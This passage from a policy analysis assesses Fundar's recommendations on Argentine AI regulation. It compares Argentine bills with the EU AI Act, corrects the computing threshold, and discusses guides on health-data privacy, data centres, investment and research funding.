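Luvini and colleagues say very little about the Act. Their review of international rules covers the voluntary principles of the OECD, UNESCO and The Public Voice, a civil society group. They mention European regulation only for its computing threshold, so they do not really assess whether Argentina should adopt the European model.

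### What Argentine bills have borrowed

*Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam* (2025), by the consultancy Niubox, found that more than half of the bills it analysed across the region would impose controls, duties or restrictions, and that the general frameworks drew on the EU AI Act. It also described Argentina's initiatives as isolated. The texts of individual bills are more mixed than these findings suggest.

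The closest match is in a 2026 bill that, like the Act, defines a regulatory sandbox as having a time limit and allowing tests in real conditions (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2026). The bill would also spare participants administrative penalties during the trial, as the Act does for those who follow the agreed plan in good faith.

Morales Gorleri's 2023 bill shares tools with the Act, such as risk assessment and certification. But the Act's main idea is to set requirements according to the risk of the use, and none of the bill's provisions that Glasserman Apicella lists does this. If the bill applied them evenly, a shop's spam filter would have to meet the same requirements as a hospital's diagnostic program. The bill is also older than the final Act, which European legislators were still negotiating in June 2023. *Responsabilidad algorítmica y promoción de la robótica, algoritmos verdes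 e inteligencia artificial* (2024) gives risk a larger role, with a register of significant risks, but it also includes certificates of good practice and support for smaller companies.

The 2024 version of *Marco regulatoria de la Inteligencia Artificial* would create a national register of AI systems. The EU AI Act also has a register, but mainly for high-risk systems. A second version of the bill in the lower house has the same opening articles. Both versions start from human rights, privacy, safety and democracy. The EU law shares these aims, but they are so common in AI policy that they are weak evidence of where the bill's text came from.

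The first three aims of Gollan's bill, *Marco Normativo y de Desarrollo de los Sistemas de IA* (2025), follow UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics almost phrase by phrase, starting with the "framework of values, principles and actions". Argentina had already adopted that non-binding recommendation, and the bill would give similar language the force of law.

The EU AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. The 2026 bill on national capacities, by contrast, explicitly covers scientific institutions that research AI, and Latorre and Manes's bill would let officials stop those institutions' work. Departing from the European law in this way would hurt Argentina, because its main contribution to base models comes from its universities.

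The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the European Union, so a Buenos Aires firm that exports hiring software there must comply whatever Congress does. A similar Argentine law could help the firm prepare, but it wouldn't replace the European assessment. This weakens the argument that Argentina must copy the Act in order to trade, although domestic rules might still matter in negotiations.

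### The computing threshold

The European threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, not the 10²⁴ that Luvini and colleagues give. These are the basic calculations a computer performs on decimal numbers, and the Act counts all those used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is well above the threshold in the article but below the one in the Act.

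A model that crosses the real threshold is still legal, but regulators presume that it poses systemic risk because they take it to have "high-impact capabilities", so that failures or misuse could do serious harm across the European market. The developer must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. If the presumption stands, the developer has to test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, which was set up under a separate rule in 2025 (Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación, 2025).

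Even at the correct value, the threshold is a poor way to tell small local models from new base models, which is what Luvini and colleagues wanted it for. It measures calculations rather than the amount of data, and a base model trained from scratch can fall far below it. They defend the figure by citing a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, but that paper doesn't support a single natural boundary. It found that as models grow, different abilities appear at different scales, some well below 10²⁴ operations.

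The mistake has little effect on the article's main argument, because no Argentine company trains models near either figure. The error would matter if a legislator copied it into a bill. A threshold of 10²⁴ would extend the heaviest duties to many more foreign models, including some that Argentine firms adapt, and their developers might decide that the Argentine market was too small to justify complying. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model on hospital notes takes a tiny fraction of that, but the resulting diagnostic tool could still count as high risk if the firm sold it in Europe.

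## What Fundar recommends, and how well the evidence supports it

### The two-speed approach

AI changes faster than Argentina can agree on rules for it, and Luvini and colleagues fear that the country will fall behind if it waits for the debate to finish. Their main recommendation is that companies and public bodies start using AI at once, while legislators, experts and the public continue to debate its proper use, bias, privacy and access to data. They also recommend that officials take on only what the state can carry out and pay for, which is sensible after the unfunded 2019 plan and the centre that never opened.

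The approach settles almost nothing about what a law should contain. Luvini and colleagues don't propose which uses Congress should ban, which agency should enforce the rules or who should pay when a system causes harm. They describe the bills of 2024 without endorsing any, so even a deputy who agreed with them would not know how to vote on Gollan's bill. They also set no date for the debate to end. These gaps are understandable in an article about industrial policy, but Argentina has no AI law while the debate continues, which is also what Milei wants.

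It is also unclear which uses can safely start before the debate ends. *Guía práctica para el desarrollo ético de sistemas basados en IA* (Feole, Dias and colleagues, 2023) describes two Buenos Aires city government projects that would suit the fast track. One sorts photographs of recyclable waste that residents send through the city's chatbot, and the other recommends training courses. Mistakes in these systems would do little harm, such as putting a bottle in the wrong bin or suggesting an unsuitable course. A system that decides who gets a loan or a disability benefit could do far more damage before Congress agreed on any rules. The two-speed approach needs a way to tell these cases apart, and the risk levels in the EU AI Act are one option.

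### The guides on ethics and health data

Fundar's own earlier work gives a reason not to postpone questions of bias and privacy. Feole and colleagues, who wrote their guide with the city government, observe that developers usually address ethics late, by patching a system that has already done some harm. They propose a questionnaire for teams to answer from the first design through public use. The team records the system's purpose, where the data came from, whether people consented and why it chose a particular algorithm. It checks for bias in the data, in the finished algorithm and in the system once it is in use. Performance tends to decline as circumstances change, so the team keeps monitoring the system and retrains it when necessary.

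The guide's example of bank lending shows why these checks take skill. If a bank's staff have favoured men, an algorithm trained on their decisions can reproduce or widen that bias, even if the data omits applicants' gender. Feole and colleagues therefore advise including gender in the training data so that developers can correct the result. Elsewhere they suggest removing personal data to protect privacy, so a team has to weigh correcting bias against protecting privacy.

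On transparency, Fundar accepts that nobody can fully explain how some algorithms reach their results. Developers can still disclose the system's purpose, its data, whether it makes decisions or only predictions, and who is responsible in a dispute. A chatbot should tell users that an algorithm is answering them and offer a way to reach a person.

The main weakness is that developers largely check themselves. Users and specialists take part in the testing, but the developers decide how much bias is acceptable, and no outside body has to approve their answers. Feole and colleagues also consider the purpose of single-task algorithms low-risk, because nobody can use them for anything else. But a credit-scoring program has a single task and can still discriminate, which is why the EU AI Act classifies it as high-risk.

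Medical records are a harder case. *Guía práctica para la protección de datos personales en salud* (López, Alonso Alemany and colleagues, 2023) explains how to share them without identifying patients. Removing names is not enough, and the guide cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who estimated in 2000 that date of birth, postcode and gender together could identify 87% of the US population. The data a hospital or ministry should release depends on who requests it. The guide advises hospitals to share the minimum, withhold data when in doubt and plan to destroy shared data after use.

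| Who asks | What they should receive |
|---|---|
| A paediatrician who needs her patients' last consultations | Identified records, with a stated reason and a log of access if other doctors' consultations are included |
| A hospital director planning emergency shifts | Records without identifying fields or doctors' free-text notes, unless there is a good reason |
| A health ministry looking for early signs of an epidemic | A list of symptoms extracted from the notes, if possible, instead of the notes |
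| Researchers with ethics approval | The same kind of extract |
| An organisation that wants to publish open data | Synthetic records only |
| A citizen making a freedom of information request | Totals, sometimes without groups of fewer than about ten cases |

K-anonymity is one way to measure the remaining risk. A hospital counts how many records share each combination of indirect identifiers in a table, such as age group and district. The table is k-anonymous if every combination appears at least k times. With k = 10, someone who knows only a patient's age group and district cannot tell which of at least ten records is hers. To reach k = 10, the hospital can replace exact ages with ranges, or delete a record that remains unique.

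This protection does not hide the diagnosis if all ten records show the same one, because a snooper can learn it without knowing which record belongs to the patient. One patient may also account for several records, as in the guide's own sample table, so a hospital should count patients instead of records.

The advice on hashing needs more caution. López and colleagues suggest hashing direct identifiers that a hospital cannot simply delete. A hash turns a value, such as an identity number, into a fixed-length string of characters. Argentine identity numbers have at most eight digits, so anyone with an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million possibilities and look for the match, unless the hospital adds a secret key to the calculation.

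López and colleagues recommend releasing only synthetic records as open data. These records imitate the statistical properties of the originals. They acknowledge that the technique is still hard to apply, so for now a cautious hospital would publish only totals or nothing. Developers would then have more difficulty getting the large, representative datasets that Fundar also considers necessary.

Fundar's later work still covers these concerns, but more briefly. Luvini and colleagues leave bias and privacy to the longer debate. They cite the health guide as an example of how the state could use AI, although it is about protecting records. They borrow Feole's definition of a regulatory sandbox but do not recommend one for Argentina. That is a missed opportunity, because a sandbox would connect the two speeds by letting officials use the results of early trials when they write the rules. In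 its current agenda, Fundar describes the region's problems as low adoption and fragmented efforts, and calls for a strategy that sets priorities.

### Data centres

Milei's government has made data centres the most visible part of its AI plans. Luvini and colleagues argue that hosting servers adds little by itself, because an Argentine company or research group can rent computing power remotely at the same cost wherever the servers are. A firm in California could train models at a data centre in Patagonia without giving a laboratory in Córdoba any extra capacity. They compare AI with nuclear energy, where Argentina has engineers and know-how as well as uranium, and write that in AI it should likewise offer more than cold weather, water and few rules.

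They would welcome the investment on four conditions:

- The government should assess how it will tax data centres, which bring in substantial direct revenue only if they pay tax on their property and computing equipment.
- It should check that power stations and the grid can meet the extra demand.
- It should write specific environmental rules, especially on water and energy efficiency.
- Investors should agree to train people in Argentina and to develop local suppliers for the components that can be made there.

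A rough calculation shows why electricity matters. A 500-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would use

500 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 4.4 million megawatt-hours,

or about 3% of Argentina's electricity consumption. Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore have all restricted new data centres at times to protect their supply. Luvini and colleagues consider small nuclear reactors a promising source of power, though not in the short term. That caution is justified, since Argentina began building a small reactor of its own, CAREM, in 2014 and has not finished it.

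The condition on tax conflicts with existing policy. In 2024, Congress passed an incentive regime for large investments that lets approved projects import equipment duty-free and guarantees their tax treatment for 30 years. It also requires investors to spend a fifth of their supplier budget locally, but only where Argentine firms can match market terms. Luvini and colleagues do not discuss this regime, although it limits what a later government could negotiate.

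Fundar also gives no figures for the claim that remote computing costs the same, which is not quite right. Cloud companies charge different prices in different regions, and Amazon's servers in São Paulo have long cost more to rent than those in Virginia. This helps Fundar's argument, because an Argentine researcher can train a model on distant servers and so can choose the cheaper region. Distance matters more for software that must react in a fraction of a second, such as a program controlling machinery.

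A government could also ask an investor in a local data centre to reserve some computing power for universities, free or at a discount. The four conditions don't include this, which is odd because Luvini and colleagues treat computing power as necessary for the whole value chain. Reserving capacity would address their objection that a data centre does not automatically help local users.

Local hosting can also make it easier to handle sensitive records, because Law 25,326 restricts transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. But the location of a server does not determine who controls the data, since US authorities can order an American company to hand over data it stores abroad. A modest public or university facility could give hospitals more control over their data than a huge foreign-owned one in Argentina.

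Building data centres would bring foreign currency, temporary jobs and perhaps new power lines. Luvini and colleagues say data centres are among the segments of AI that add the least value, but do not measure these gains. Their value chain does not support the ranking either, since infrastructure is an input to all three links. A more convincing argument would be that the chips and models come from abroad, so Argentina would keep little of the revenue without taxes and agreements with local suppliers.

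### Does light regulation attract investment?

Milei's government expects companies to bring AI projects to Argentina because it promises not to regulate them. This is plausible, since rules cost money to follow and can delay a product, and a company about to spend billions wants to know that they won't change. El Cronista reported that the government was also relying on Argentina's natural resources and climate, and that Milei had spoken about AI and energy at the G7 summit in June 2024. Some legislators share his distrust of European rules. The sponsors of a sandbox bill in the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación cite the EU AI Act's effects in practice as a reason to test systems first.

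Fundar replies that deregulation is not enough. Luvini and colleagues argue that a country relying on it alone will at best adopt technology made elsewhere, because developing its own also requires researchers, trained workers and good data. This argument does not show that light regulation is harmful. Their own two-speed approach would let adoption go ahead without an AI law, so they disagree with Milei more about public investment than about what Congress should do now.

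In October 2025, OpenAI and the Argentine company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia that could cost up to US$25 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it in a video, which *Lo real en duda* (Rodríguez Soifer, 2025) used to illustrate how AI blurs the line between authentic and synthetic content. The announcement gives the government's position some support, but a letter of intent does not oblige anyone to build. The companies also planned to use the incentive regime for large investments, so tax breaks may explain their interest better than the absence of AI rules.

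There are other reasons to doubt that AI rules matter much to this kind of investor. A company that sells a model in Europe must comply with the EU AI Act even if it trained the model in Patagonia. Chile and Brazil have attracted data centres while their legislators debated broad AI laws. According to figures Luvini and colleagues collected, Chile expected investments of up to US$4 billion by 2028, and companies had announced more than US$4 billion for Brazil between 2024 and 2034. A pending law evidently doesn't keep all investors away, though both countries might have attracted more without one.

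A lack of rules could also do harm. The experts who spoke at the lower house's hearing on AI wanted legal limits, and El Cronista warned in the headline of its report that without them Argentina might lose access to the trade agreement between the European Union and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Fundar does not use this argument in its article. To do so, it would need to identify which terms of the agreement depend on an AI law.

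### Data, the state and a reference centre

The recommendations for the public sector are more practical. Almost every Argentine government has called data an asset, but some national and provincial offices still keep their files on paper or manage critical data in spreadsheets. Luvini and colleagues propose a programme with rules for using, protecting and exchanging data among levels of government and companies. Offices that work on paper must digitise their files before they can adopt most AI tools, so the fast track will take years for part of the state.

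Fundar also recommends that the state become an "intelligent user" of AI, able to choose, buy and use suitable tools and train its staff. It argues that this would improve services and set an example for everyone else. According to Fundar, Argentine public bodies have so far used AI in isolated projects that did not spread, partly because each new administration reorganises the state and loses what the last one learned. This explanation fits the history of the national plans, but Fundar doesn't list the projects or compare them with any that survived. SIGEN's June 2026 guide has since addressed part of the problem by telling agencies to justify, test and document their systems, but it doesn't provide the staff or money to do so.

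Fundar also recommends connecting researchers with companies. Argentine computing researchers tend to publish articles instead of developing products, because publications count for more in the competition for jobs and scarce grants. Luvini and colleagues would change the incentives, salaries and rules at CONICET, the national research council, and give a larger role to intermediaries such as Fundación Sadosky. They also want a reference centre, along the lines of CAMIA, that would hire leading specialists and work with scientists abroad.

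Fundar's model for an Argentine centre is Chile, which has a national AI centre, CENIA, and a laboratory run with the French computing institute Inria. Fundar does not assess whether either has helped Chilean companies or estimate what an Argentine centre would cost. The recommendation to change researchers' incentives seems better supported, because it addresses a specific cause and would not require a new institution that the next president could close.

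### Research funding and the supply of specialists

Luvini and colleagues make their strongest case for public spending by distinguishing the stock of skilled people from the flow of new ones. Argentina can develop AI today because it has already trained many specialists. Budget cuts at universities reduce the number who will join them, so the damage appears slowly. In simple terms,

stock next year = stock this year + new specialists − specialists who leave.

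Suppose a country has 1,000 AI specialists, trains 100 a year and loses 80. If cuts halve the number it trains, the total falls by 30 a year. After one year the loss is only 3%, which is easy to dismiss, but after five it is 15%. Because a degree takes several years, the number of graduates may not start to fall until well after the cuts.

Private universities can't easily fill the gap, because many of their technical teachers trained at the national ones. Research also keeps teachers up to date in a field that changes quickly. Lower salaries can also push existing specialists to leave. The reasoning is convincing, but Luvini and colleagues give no figures for the number of specialists, graduates or departures, so they cannot show how fast Argentina is approaching a shortage.

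They do record earlier support. Besides backing 82 companies and developers between 2016 and 2022, the national agency for research and innovation gave 17 academic centres a total of 320 million pesos for AI work. CONICET received the most, followed by universities such as Litoral and Buenos Aires.

Inflation makes the academic centres' total of 320 million pesos hard to interpret, because the article does not give the amounts by year. At the average official exchange rate, that sum was worth about US$21 million in 2016 but only about US$2.5 million in 2022. The agency's 2023 call offered up to as many pesos to a single project. The figures show that a small programme existed and could be lost, but they count only its recipients, not the products, exports or trained people it produced.

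Events since January 2025 mostly support Fundar's complaint about public spending. Congress passed a law to increase university funding and overrode Milei's veto in October 2025, but the government suspended the law until legislators specified where the money would come from. The agency's 2026 call for AI projects is evidence against the complaint, but it does not replace the university budgets that pay for training future specialists.
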